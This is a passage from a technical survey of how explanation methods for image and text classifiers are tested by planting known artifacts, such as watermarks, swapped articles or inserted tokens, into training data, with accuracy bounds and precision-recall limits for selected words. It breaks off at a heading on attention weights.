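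Because of the guarantee, a test has to check selectors for different faults than maps. If a model can reach high accuracy only by using injected words, a map of it may miss those words completely, but a selector normally can't leave them all out, because the predictor could then do no better than chance. The selector is more likely to keep words that the predictor doesn't use and to leave out some of the injected ones. The exception is a selector that passes the label to the predictor through its choice of words, which can produce high accuracy without any of the injected words.

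### Artifacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues ran image experiments that show how maps perform when the right answer is known. They needed a task that a network could hardly do well on without an artifact. They trained ResNet-34, a common 34-layer image network, on an existing collection of bird photographs and found the four pairs of species it confused most. Then they downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr, with 1,000 for training and 100 for the final test.

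For the main experiment, they trained 100 networks, each on two similar species, such as two kinds of tern. They first replaced the labels with coin flips, so that the birds no longer said anything about the label. Then they altered the photographs with a positive label and left the others alone. Each network's data contained one of five alterations:

- a blur outside a central circle
- a darkening toward the center
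- a shift of colors in a vertical stripe
- random pixels in a vertical stripe
- a watermark reading "IMG" and four random digits

A network could score well only by detecting the alteration. Zhou and colleagues compared five kinds of map.

| Method | How it scores pixels |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How strongly the class score responds to a small change in each pixel |
| SmoothGrad | The average gradient over 50 copies of the image with added noise |
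| GradCAM | The responses of the network's image filters at each place |
| LIME | A linear model, fitted to the network's predictions with patches of the image hidden |
| SHAP | An approximation of Shapley values, which divide a result among the features as if they were players in a game |

Of the 100 networks, 70 passed 95% accuracy on the test photographs. For these, the effective region should have received nearly all of the attribution, whatever its size. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69% of the attribution to regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. Going by these averages, a pixel inside the region scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside.

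That is clearly better than chance, and on some photographs a person might spot the artifact from such a map. The larger problem is that the results depended strongly on the type of alteration. Someone looking for an unknown artifact cannot tell whether it is a type that SHAP detects well.

As a network learns, its accuracy can rise only if it relies more on the alteration, so the share should rise too. Zhou and colleagues tested this on networks saved at different points in training. The share rose consistently for SHAP with the watermark, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and alteration.

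Another 100 runs varied how visible the alteration was. The watermark's font size, for example, ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave larger watermarks a higher share, and the other combinations showed no consistent trend. People need maps most for artifacts that they would not notice themselves, and none of the methods reliably found those.

The last image experiment kept some of the original labels. Let r be the probability that a photograph keeps its label, from 0.5 (a coin flip) to 1. The birds then become useful too, and the artifact's fair share is harder to define. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values, which average what a feature adds when it arrives first and when it arrives last. With neither bird nor artifact, accuracy is 0.5. With the artifact alone it is 1, and with the bird alone it is at most r. The artifact thus adds 0.5 to nothing and at least 1 − r to the bird. The average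 of these, divided by the total gain of 0.5, gives

artifact's share ≥ [(0.5 + 1 − r) / 2] / 0.5 = 1.5 − r

The artifact should therefore get all of the attribution at r = 0.5, at least 70% at r = 0.8 and at least half at r = 1. All 120 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. The share of attribution that SHAP gave the watermark fell as r rose, and the gradient's share stayed near the predicted range, but only on photographs with the watermark. The other alterations did not show this pattern, even with SHAP. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying because SHAP approximates Shapley values. But the comparison isn't exact, because their formula divides up accuracy over many photographs, while SHAP divides up a single prediction.

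*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt even the good results for watermarks. The researchers trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. For the first group, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a watermark. For the second, half of each had one, so the watermark was useless as a clue. The third group trained without watermarks. The first group did use the watermark, because their score dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

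The maps hardly reflected this difference. For all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution when the watermark was there, and about the average when it wasn't. Across the five methods, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's attribution. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3% of the variation between the first two groups. When Clark and colleagues reversed the color code, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, two of the methods gave the watermark less attribution, although the pictures were the same.

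This suggests that many maps respond more to bright pixels and sharp edges than to what the network learned. That could explain why SHAP gives larger watermarks a higher share, but not why the share rose during training, since the test photographs stayed the same while the network changed. Visibility therefore probably doesn't account for all of Zhou and colleagues' SHAP results, but a high share on a watermark is weak evidence unless the same method gives a lower share for a network that doesn't use the watermark.

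The maps often detected the watermark better when it was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues think that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" if there is none. Methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily add a missing one. A map of a negative photograph may therefore mislead people about why the network classified it as negative.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem in a small network that decides whether an image contains a green pixel. For images without one, the map highlighted the red and blue pixels, although only the lack of green mattered. They address this by computing the map for the answer "no green pixel" on images that do contain one. The green pixel then gets a negative score, which shows that its presence counts against that answer.

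The same omission can leave in place a shortcut that developers believe they have removed. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on skin images in which every harmless lesion came with a colorful patch. An existing correction penalized attribution to the patch for the answer "harmless". The corrected network still recognized only 17% of malignant lesions when they had a patch, apparently because it had learned that malignant lesions have none. Also penalizing the patch's negative attribution for "malignant" raised this to 43%.

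A missing feature is an even greater problem in text than in images. A map can highlight the area where a photograph's watermark could have been, but a review without the injected word has no position for a selection to mark. A tester can avoid this by swapping one word for another instead of adding one, so that texts with either label contain a word to select.

### Where the contrast breaks down

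Both graded scores and selections can explain predictions on images or text. Colored words are the most common way to show attributions for text, and keeping only the k highest scores turns an attribution map into a selection. The result looks like a selector's output, but it creates a bottleneck only if a second classifier makes the prediction from the remaining words, as in FRESH.

Selectors can also pick pixels. Sarpong and Commey describe a method by Dabkowski and Gal that trains a separate network to produce a mask for an image almost instantly, and they note that this network needs checking too. The masks explain a classifier trained on whole images, so this method has no bottleneck either. L2X and INVASE do train a predictor on the selected features, and Jethani and colleagues ran both on images, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays.

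When L2X was limited to selecting one pixel per image, the predictor identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy, even though a single pixel isn't enough to identify a digit. The selector had processed the whole image and, according to Jethani and colleagues, encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

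## Building a dataset in which the important words are known

Tying a word to the label in a dataset does not guarantee that a model will use it. A tester could write "the" into every positive beer review and find that the trained model ignores it because the adjectives already predict the label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore separates the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence a particular model's predictions. Faithfulness concerns the model, so after changing the data, the tester has to prove that the model learned to use the change.

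A tester could also tamper with the model itself, for example by overwriting some of its parameters. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that such a model makes wrong predictions, which accuracy figures would already reveal. Planting a clue in the training data instead produces a model that makes correct predictions for the wrong reason.

### Reassigning labels and changing words

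Zhou and colleagues keep each text's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, which makes the original text a poor guide to the label. They then change the text according to the new label, so that the changes are a better guide, and train a model on the resulting dataset.

Suppose a classifier uses only the original content and matches the original label on a share a of the texts. Where it matches, it is right about the new label with probability r. Where it doesn't match, it is right only if the label was flipped, which has probability 1 − r. Its expected accuracy on the new labels is

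ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

At r = 0.7, a classifier that matched 90% of the original labels (a = 0.9) would get 0.63 + 0.03 = 66% of the new ones right, and one that matched all the original labels would get 70%. If r is below 0.5, the best policy is to predict the opposite of the original label, which is right with probability 1 − r. So without the injected feature, no model can expect an accuracy above max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, expected accuracy is 50% for every value of a, so reading the review is no better than guessing.

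With more than two labels, the tester chooses a probability for each new label given each original one, and the largest of these probabilities is the cap. For example, if the tester keeps each rating on a three-star scale with probability 0.4 and changes it to each of the other two with probability 0.3, the cap is 40%.

For their text experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 beer reviews: 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They assigned the labels by coin flip (r = 0.5). Then they replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in the positive reviews and with "a" in the negative ones. Here is what this does to an invented review.

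| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | the head left a ring of foam. the aroma was an absolute delight throughout. |
| New label positive | the head left the ring of foam. the aroma was the absolute delight throughout. |
| New label negative | a head left a ring of foam. a aroma was a absolute delight throughout. |

The negative version praises the aroma, but this no longer matters because praise is now equally common under both labels. The text is also ungrammatical, but the training reviews contain the same odd grammar, so the test reviews resemble the model's training data, unlike the altered reviews in a deletion test.

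A harder version adds words that look like the clue but carry no information. Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint. The label determined the articles in the first half, while a single article, picked at random, was used throughout the second. If the label is negative and the random choice is "the", the invented review becomes "a head left a ring of foam. the aroma was the absolute delight throughout." The articles in the second half are non-correlating words, because they match the label only by chance. Another dataset swaps the halves, so that the informative articles are in the second.

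Zhou and colleagues consider selecting non-correlating articles more misleading than selecting other irrelevant words, because it gives a false impression of what the model does. A reader might dismiss a highlighted "aroma" as noise, but a highlighted "the" in the wrong half looks like part of the rule.

The same recipe works with other changes. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, randomized the labels of film-review sentences and then made one of three changes:

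- They added one word at the beginning or end, such as "awful" for one label and "brilliant" for the other.
- They added a short sentence there, such as "Overall it looks cheap." or "I like this movie."
- They replaced common words throughout the text. Besides the articles, they changed prepositions, pronouns, verbs such as "can" and "may", forms of "be", and punctuation marks. This affected 27% of the words on average.

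Adding a single word makes it clearest what the explanation should mark. If a whole sentence is added, the tester knows where the information is but not how much of the sentence the model needs. For example, the model might recognize "Overall it looks cheap" from "cheap" alone, and an explanation that marked only that word would then be right.

### Adding new tokens to copies of real texts

Bastings and colleagues leave the original data in place and add to it. Their recipe begins as follows:

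1. Decide what kind of shortcut the explanation should be able to reveal.
2. Draw texts at random from the original data and copy them.
3. Insert special tokens at random positions in each copy, and set its label according to the tokens.
4. Add the copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20% larger.
5. Train one model on the enlarged data and another model of the same design on the original data.

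The altered copies make up one sixth of the enlarged dataset. Bastings and colleagues did not tune this proportion. They wanted enough copies for the model to learn the shortcut, but not so many that it would get worse at the original task.

The tokens are new to the model's vocabulary. In a demonstration with BERT, Bastings and colleagues called them "zeroa" and "onea". An existing word would also work, but only if the data contained no counterexamples. For example, a tester who used "not" to signal a negative label would have to make sure that no positive text contained it.

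The recipe has three types of shortcut. The table applies them to an invented review, "a slow but lovely film", whose original label is 1.

| Type | Rule | Altered text | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | "zeroa" means 0 and "onea" means 1 | a slow zeroa but lovely film | 0 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if "contoken" is also in the text | a slow zeroa but lovely contoken film | 0 |
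| Ordered pair | If both tokens are present, the one that comes first decides | a slow zeroa but lovely onea film | 0 |

The single token imitates a model that labels a comment toxic because it mentions a particular group. The other two imitate shortcuts like "3 out of 10" in a film review. The "3" means little without the other words, and the same words scattered or reordered are not a rating. In the experiments, the two tokens of a pair were at most 50 tokens apart.

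For the two-token shortcuts, some of the original texts also receive one of the special tokens and keep their label. For example, "A slow zeroa but lovely film" would still have the label 1. Without such texts, a model could learn the token-in-context rule from "zeroa" and "onea" alone and ignore "contoken", because "contoken" would never affect the label. Also, if special tokens appeared only in altered texts, the model might treat those texts as a separate kind of input.

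### Proving that the model uses the injected words

When the labels have been reassigned, accuracy above the cap is evidence that the model uses the injection. A model can also exceed the cap by luck, because the reassigned labels of a small test set may happen to suit its guesses. For N test texts and a cap p*, the probability that a model without access to the injection reaches accuracy p is at most

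Σ C(N, n) (p*)ⁿ (1 − p*)^(N − n), summed from n = pN to N

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose which n of the N texts the model gets right. (If pN is not a whole number, Zhou and colleagues round it down.)

The beer-review models all exceeded 97% accuracy on 1,000 test reviews with r = 0.5, which they could not have done by luck. A model that ignored the articles would have a 50% chance of guessing each label correctly, so its chance of getting at least 970 right would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁴⁴.

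Suppose a tester keeps 70% of the labels and the model gets 75% accuracy on 100 texts. That is above the cap of 70%, but a model that read the original content perfectly and ignored the injected words would average 70 correct answers with a standard deviation of 4.6, and would get 75 or more with a probability of about 0.16. A score of 75% therefore does not prove that the model uses the injected words.

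| r | Test texts | Accuracy | Probability without the injected words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 97% | 2 × 10⁻²⁴⁴ |
| 0.7 | 100 | 75% | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 75% | 0.0003 |

The last row shows that a larger test set can rule out luck at the same accuracy. But ruling out luck proves only that the model uses the injection for some of its predictions. A model with 75% accuracy at r = 0.7 could still get most of its answers from the original text, and an explanation that marked the original words would often be right. To be confident that an explanation should mark the injection, we need both a low cap and high accuracy. Even at r = 0.5 and 97% accuracy, something other than the injection may influence the 3% of predictions that are wrong, but Zhou and colleagues consider that share too small to matter.

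The calculation also assumes that the tester did not use the test labels to choose the model. Someone who trains twenty models and reports the one with the best test accuracy is more likely to get a high accuracy by chance than someone who trains only one.

Bastings and colleagues check their models on a fully synthetic test set, in which every text contains the shortcut and the shortcut determines the label. A model that has learned the rule should label nearly every text correctly. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the lowest accuracy was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word.

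They then give the same test set to the control model, which was trained only on the original data. It should do no better than chance, because the label no longer depends on what the text says. All the control models scored 50%, including those for toxic comments, where only 9% of the original texts are toxic and always answering "not toxic" would score 91% on ordinary data.

Because the labels are chosen at random, the original content can't predict them. The control model checks whether the tester randomized them correctly. If a programming error had put most "onea" tokens into reviews that were already positive, the control model would score well above 50%.

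Another comparison uses the original test set to check that the model can still judge ordinary reviews after learning the shortcut. If it could not, the explanations would be of a very different model from the one a developer would use. On average, training with shortcuts lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points.

These checks are convincing for the single token but incomplete for the two-token shortcuts, because every text in the synthetic test set contains both tokens. A model would also score 100% if it based its label on "zeroa" or "onea" whether or not "contoken" was present, or on only the first special token of an ordered pair. The lone tokens in the training data discourage such rules, but the two checks would not detect them. A tester can detect them by measuring accuracy on texts with a lone token. If the original labels were balanced, a model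 that wrongly based its label on "zeroa" in those texts would mislabel about half of them.

### Why unchanged words can belong to the target

Once a model has passed these checks, the tester needs a list of the words that an explanation may mark. This list must include more than the words that the tester changed in the text.

In the invented beer review, the articles are words 1, 4, 8 and 11 ("the", "a", "the" and "an"). If the new label is negative, the tester changes words 1, 8 and 11 to "a" and leaves word 4 unchanged because it is already "a". The model can still use word 4 just as it can use the others, because word 4 would have been "the" if the label had been positive.

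Zhou and colleagues deal with this through the effective regions introduced with the bird photographs. For each possible change m, the effective region on a text x is the set of positions where the changed text differs from the original:

φₘ(x) = { i : word i of m(x) ≠ word i of x }

The target is the union of these sets over all the changes the tester might have made. In the example, the effective region is {1, 8, 11} for changing the articles to "a" and {4, 11} for changing them to "the". Their union, {1, 4, 8, 11}, contains all four articles.

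The union also covers a model that relies on the absence of a word. Suppose a tester replaces the first word of every positive review with "well" and the last word of every negative review with "indeed". The model could learn to check only the first word and answer "negative" whenever it is not "well". For a negative review beginning with "murky", the correct explanation would mark "murky", which the tester never touched. This explanation would be counted as wrong if scored against "indeed" alone, but right if scored against the union of the first and last positions.

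Nothing outside the union can help a model beat the cap, but the model may need only some of the words inside the union. It could ignore "indeed" in this example, and a single article is enough to identify a beer review's label in the simpler of the two article datasets. The test therefore shows that selecting a word outside the union is a mistake, but it doesn't show that an explanation must include every word inside it.

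The recipe by Bastings and colleagues avoids most of this uncertainty. Most of their training texts contain no special tokens and can have either label, so the absence of "onea" does not imply the label 0. The model must therefore recognize "zeroa" too in order to classify the synthetic texts correctly. In the single-token version, each synthetic text has only one informative token, so an explanation that leaves it out does not show the reason for the prediction.

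Some designs add no words to the texts of one label. Zhou and Shah call a change symmetric if it alters the texts of both labels and asymmetric if it alters only those labeled 1. When they added words asymmetrically, they did not score the texts labeled 0, because those texts had no added word to mark.

### Two earlier image datasets

The idea of planting features in natural data is older than these recipes. Zhou and colleagues developed theirs partly because two image datasets had faults.

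In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs. They placed all the birds in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified pictures of empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so the researchers concluded that it had learned to use the background. One of their two target maps gave all the credit to the background.

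The 97% shows that the background was enough for the network, but not that the network ignored the animals, which also predicted the label perfectly. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset and found that it had high accuracy with the background alone, the animals alone and both together. A saliency map that highlighted a dog could therefore have been correct, but it would have been scored as a mistake against the target map.

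Reassigning the labels would fix this. The tester would flip a coin for each animal, use the result as the label, and place the animal in front of the sky for heads or the forest for tails. Dogs would then appear equally often with both labels, so a network could reach high accuracy only by using the background.

For *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of objects into ten kinds of scenes, making 1,000 images for each of the 100 pairs. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the object lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is chance level for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly. Replacing the scene with gray lowered the scene network's accuracy to 9.8%, while the object network's stayed above 90%. Yang and Kim infer that the object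 matters more to the object network than to the scene network, so a good attribution method should rate it as more important in the object network.

This comparison is fairly safe because each object appears equally often in every scene and so doesn't help identify the scene. The evidence is weaker for another set of networks, which Yang and Kim trained on scenes where a dog appeared only in some classes. When every bamboo forest had a dog and no other scene did, the network recognized 97% of the forests with the dog and 78% without it, so it didn't need the dog for most of them. Zhou and colleagues object that the dog isn't guaranteed to deserve a high attribution, because the scene predicts the label perfectly and a network could always rely on the scene alone.

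The 19-point drop suggests that the network used the dog, but images of a forest without a dog, or of an object on plain gray, are unlike any in its training data. Zhou and colleagues argue that tests on such images cannot distinguish a network that relied on the missing part from one that handles unfamiliar images badly. Their own proof avoids this problem by using accuracy on test data made the same way as the training data.

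They found another weakness in both designs. Cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole. A network could recognize the animal from the edge of the background, so a map that highlights only the background does not prove that the animal was irrelevant. For the same reason, testers working with text should check that the words around an injection do not reveal it. If a tester replaced "an" with "the" before "orange" in some reviews but deleted "an" in others, the missing article could also become a clue.

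### When the original text still predicts the label

Real shortcuts usually appear alongside useful evidence, which corresponds to an r above 0.5. For the bird photographs, Shapley values gave the artifact a share of at least 1.5 − r if the model was perfect. The general bound also covers imperfect models.

Let M be the injected words, O the original content and p the model's accuracy. The function a gives the accuracy when the model has only some of these features. Zhou and colleagues do not measure it by blanking out the rest, since that would create unfamiliar inputs. They define a(M) by supposing that the model cannot distinguish two texts with the same injected words, and so may give one text the answer it would have given the other. Because texts with the same injected words always have the same label, a(M) = p, and adding O does not change this. As before, the accuracy is 0.5 with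 neither and at most r with O alone. The Shapley value of M, the average of what it adds to nothing and to O, is therefore at least ½ (2p − 0.5 − r). Dividing by the total gain, p − 0.5, gives M's share of the credit:

share of M ≥ (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For a perfect model at r = 0.6, the injected words alone raise the accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Added to the original text, they raise it from at most 0.6 to 1, a gain of at least 0.4. The average of the two gains is at least 0.45, or 90% of the total gain of 0.5, so the original text can account for at most 10%. If the model's accuracy were 95% instead of 100%, the injected words' share would be at least 0.8/0.9, or about 89%.

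The bound is a minimum because the model may be poor at predicting the new labels from the original text. If it could predict only 52% of them correctly from that text, the injected words should get 98% of the credit. The bound also depends on accepting Shapley values as the right definition of credit. Zhou and colleagues say that any decline in the injection's share as r rises would be reasonable, and they leave open whether a(M) = p is a sensible consequence of the definition.

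The bound is of little use for word selections. If nine of ten selected words are injected, the tenth does not necessarily deserve 10% of the credit. At r = 0.6, a tester also cannot rule out that the model used the tenth word. Assigning every label by coin flip avoids both problems.

### Choosing between the recipes

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, offer a third option that changes only the labels. They pick two words at random and give the same label to every training review that contains both. For each pair, they choose the label that was less common among those reviews, so that the model has to learn something new. They continue only if the trained model follows the rule on at least 90% of the relevant test reviews.

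The texts remain natural, but the proof is weak. If "hops" is one of the chosen words and nearly always occurs with "malt", the model may use "malt" instead, and an explanation that correctly marks "malt" would lose points. Sippy and colleagues recommend averaging over many random word pairs so that no explanation method is unfairly disadvantaged. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because if two words always occur together, a perfect method and a method that picks one of them at random would get the same average score.

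| | Zhou and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | Sippy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the texts | Every text with a suitable word | New tokens in added copies, and lone tokens in some originals | None |
| Change to the labels | Reassigned for the whole dataset | Set by the tokens in the copies | Changed in reviews with the chosen words |
| Evidence of use | Accuracy above a known cap | Near 100% on synthetic texts, with a control model at chance | At least 90% agreement with the rule |
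| What remains uncertain | Which of several equivalent words the model uses | How much the rest of the text contributes | Whether the model uses related words instead |

The random labels in the recipe by Zhou and colleagues give the strongest proof that the words meant to be irrelevant are irrelevant, but they also mean that the model does nothing a developer would want. Their beer-review classifier learns to tell "a" from "the", and an explanation method might handle this simple task better or worse than sentiment classification.

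The classifier made by Bastings and colleagues still judges sentiment or toxicity almost as well as before, so it has learned the shortcut in addition to the original task. This makes it harder to claim that the rest of the text is unimportant. When "onea" appears in a glowing review, the praise may contribute to the model's confidence in the label 1, even though the token alone would have been enough. The 100% accuracy shows that the token determines the label whenever it conflicts with the content. Bastings and colleagues therefore claim only that the special tokens are the most important ones. They repeated the test with tokens that always contradicted the original label, so that the content would count against the prediction, and the results were very similar.

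Neither recipe needs much computation. Zhou and colleagues need one trained model for each dataset, and the binomial check takes almost no computation. Bastings and colleagues also need control models, but they can use one control for all the shortcuts with the same data and type of network. Their experiments, including many configurations of the explanation methods, took 35 hours on specialized chips. It is therefore practical to train several models per dataset, which Zhou and colleagues did for the beer reviews because the results varied between runs. Bastings and colleagues used a single run for each setting.

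A tester who wants to know whether a selection contains useless words should start with random labels for the whole dataset. The added tokens are better for testing whether an explanation would expose a shortcut in an otherwise useful classifier.

### A checklist of design errors

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) sets four requirements for a test of attributions: it should leave the model unchanged, avoid inputs unfamiliar to the model, have a right answer that the tester can verify, and use a measure that responds to changes in the attribution. Most of the errors below make the right answer less certain than it looks.

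- The original content still predicts the label. High accuracy then doesn't show which clue the model used.
- A natural word always accompanies the chosen one. The model may have learned the companion.
- Accuracy exceeds the cap on too few texts, or the tester picked the best of many models by their test scores.
- The proof relies on blanked or cut-out inputs, which may confuse the model for other reasons.
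- The target includes only the words changed in that particular text, so it rejects explanations based on absence.
- The target requires every injected word when the model could manage with one.
- A shortcut has two tokens, but no test text contains only one of them.
- Some texts offer nothing to change. A review without articles has no clue in it, and no explanation of its label can be right.
- All the tested models use the injected feature. An explanation method that marks any strange token would then get full marks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that attribution methods can point to an artifact that the model doesn't use. The tester needs a model that ignores the feature for comparison, as in the watermark experiment with cats and dogs.
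- The tester tries only one kind of shortcut. A method that finds a single token may fail on a pair.

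## Scoring selected words: rationale models and attention

Once a tester has planted words in a dataset and shown that the model uses them, scoring a selection is a matter of counting. Zhou and colleagues use two measures from information retrieval. If F is the set of selected words and F_C the set of informative ones, then

precision = |F ∩ F_C| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ F_C| / |F_C|

Precision is the share of the selected words that are informative. Recall is the share of the informative words that the selection includes.

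A selection can easily score well on precision or recall alone. Suppose a review has 100 words, and 8 of them are informative articles. Selecting all 100 words gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.08, and the reader learns nothing from it. Selecting only one of these articles gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.125, because the other seven are left out. The number of selected words also limits how high the two scores can be.

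| Words selected | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 1 |

Five words can't cover eight articles, and twelve words must include at least four that are not informative. Only a selection of exactly eight words can score 1 on both precision and recall. Selectors with similar precision can therefore differ in how close they come to the highest precision possible for the number of words they pick. A selector that picks 12 words and gets 7 articles has a precision of 0.58, close to the limit of 0.67. A selector that picks 5 words and gets 3 articles has a precision of 0.60, well below the limit of 1. Combining the measures into an F1 score doesn't remove the problem, because the highest possible F1 is 0.77 for five words and 0.80 for twelve.

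### The best achievable curve

A fair comparison needs the best achievable score at each selection rate. If a share q of all the words is informative and the selector picks a share s, then

highest precision = min(1, q/s)

highest recall = min(1, s/q)

As the selection rate s increases, the precision limit stays at 1 until s reaches q and then falls. The recall limit rises linearly to 1 at s = q and stays there. A selector that picks words at random gives the lower reference lines, with an expected precision of q at every rate and an expected recall of s.

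These formulas treat the dataset as one long text, which lets the selector pick more words from some reviews than from others. The limit is lower if every review must have the same selection rate. Suppose two 100-word reviews contain 4 and 12 informative articles, and the selection rate is 8%. A selector that can divide its 16 words freely can pick all 16 articles. If it must pick 8 words from each review, it gets at most 4 articles from the first and 8 from the second, so precision and recall over the two reviews are both 12/16, or 0.75. Zhou and colleagues draw both curves. The right one to compare with depends on whether the training objective controls the selection rate for each review or only on average.

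### Selecting articles from beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues tested two of the select-then-predict designs. The 2016 model by Lei and colleagues is trained with reinforcement learning, while HardKuma, by Bastings and colleagues, uses a continuous relaxation. They used the 12,000 beer reviews with labels assigned by coin flip, in which every article is "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones.

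They changed the training objective in two ways. They removed the penalty on scattered selections, because articles are scattered. They also replaced the penalty on length with a penalty for missing a target selection rate:

λ × | selected words in the batch / all words in the batch − target rate |

This penalty made training much more stable, especially for the reinforcement-learning model. It applies to a whole batch, the group of reviews that the model processes together in training, so the selector can pick more words from reviews with more articles. The higher of the two curves is therefore the relevant one.

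Articles make up 7.9% of the words, which gives the following limits at the five target rates.

| Target selection rate | Highest precision | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 9% | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 11% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 13% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.53 | 1.00 |

All the models exceeded 97% accuracy. The reinforcement-learning model came close to the limits for both precision and recall at every target rate, and so did the relaxation model at every rate except 7%. This is a strong result because the selectors were trained without labels showing which words mattered, and random selection would have had a precision of about 0.08.

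At 7%, the relaxation model tended to select the first few words of every review, whatever they were, along with some articles. In a test review that begins "enjoyed @ la cave the bulles", the selection includes "enjoyed". This word was useless for predicting the label, which had been decided by a coin flip. But the label is positive, so a reader would naturally conclude that the model had recognized praise. The model's accuracy did not reveal the fault, because a few articles are enough for a correct prediction.

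### How a selector can get stuck

Zhou and colleagues do not explain the faulty run. One possible cause is a problem that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls interlocking. The predictor learns only from the words it receives. If the selector favors poor words early in training, the predictor gets better at using those words and stays bad at using others. Switching to better words would then increase the error at first, so the selector keeps selecting the poor ones.

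The paper tests this by causing the problem deliberately. The researchers first trained a predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review, then trained the selector and predictor together to predict the aroma rating. The first sentence is usually about appearance, and annotators had marked the evidence for aroma there in only 0.5% of the test reviews.

The 2016 design selected the first sentence in 14.5% of the test reviews after 10 rounds of this preliminary training, and in 80.5% after 20 rounds. Its F1 score against the annotators' choices fell from 61.5 to 11.0 out of 100, but its accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 76.8%. Someone who monitored only accuracy would have seen a slightly weaker model and missed that the selector had settled on the wrong sentence.

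These selections are poor, but the highlighted sentence did contain the information behind the prediction. The predictor received only that sentence, and a reviewer who likes a beer's appearance often likes its aroma too. The selection of "enjoyed" was false in a way these are not, because the labels were coin flips and the word contained none of the information behind the prediction.

The paper's remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each word weighted by the selector's scores. This predictor guides the selector, and an extra term in the objective keeps its predictions close to those of the first predictor, which receives only the selected words. After 20 rounds of preliminary training, A2R selected the first sentence in 41.5% of the aroma reviews, about half as often as the older design. But the remedy doesn't always work. When the target was the palate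 rating, A2R selected the first sentence in 97.0% of the reviews.

### Articles that carry no information

In the harder datasets, only one half of each review has informative articles. The articles in the other half are all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues trained both kinds of model at target rates of 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, and all again exceeded 97% accuracy.

The selected words were almost all articles, but not always the informative ones. The reinforcement-learning model in particular missed some informative articles and selected non-correlating ones, and its precision was well below the limit. Zhou and colleagues show both models' selections for a review that begins "enjoyed @ la cave" and has three articles in each half. The relaxation model selected only informative articles, whichever half they were in. The reinforcement-learning model also selected non-correlating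 articles, and it missed one informative article when the informative ones were in the second half.

How serious this is depends on the target rate, because the penalty applies when a selector picks too few words as well as too many. Informative articles make up only about 4% of the words, so a model with a target of 9% has to pick other words too. The table compares the highest possible precision with the precision of a hypothetical selector that finds articles perfectly but can't tell the halves apart.

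| Target rate | Limit, first half informative | Any article, first half informative | Limit, second half informative | Any article, second half informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 7% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

At a target rate of 9%, the imaginary selector reaches the precision limit even though it selects every non-correlating article. At 3%, it gets only half the possible precision. Low target rates are therefore the better test, because a selector that picks "the" from the wrong half at 3% could have picked an informative article instead. Zhou and colleagues observed non-correlating articles in the selections even at low rates.

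They suggest that the reinforcement-learning model may have done worse because training with REINFORCE is difficult. When a useless article shares a mask with an informative one, REINFORCE gives both credit for the correct prediction.

Precision has a blind spot here, because it treats all uninformative words alike. Consider a 100-word review with 8 articles, of which 4 are informative. Each of these selections contains 8 words:

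| Selection | Precision | Recall | Share of selected words that are non-correlating articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 informative and 4 non-correlating articles | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 informative articles and 4 other words | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 informative article and 7 opening words | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two selections have the same precision and recall but would give a reader different ideas about the model. A tester who has planted non-correlating words should separately report how often the selection includes them.

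### Attention weights

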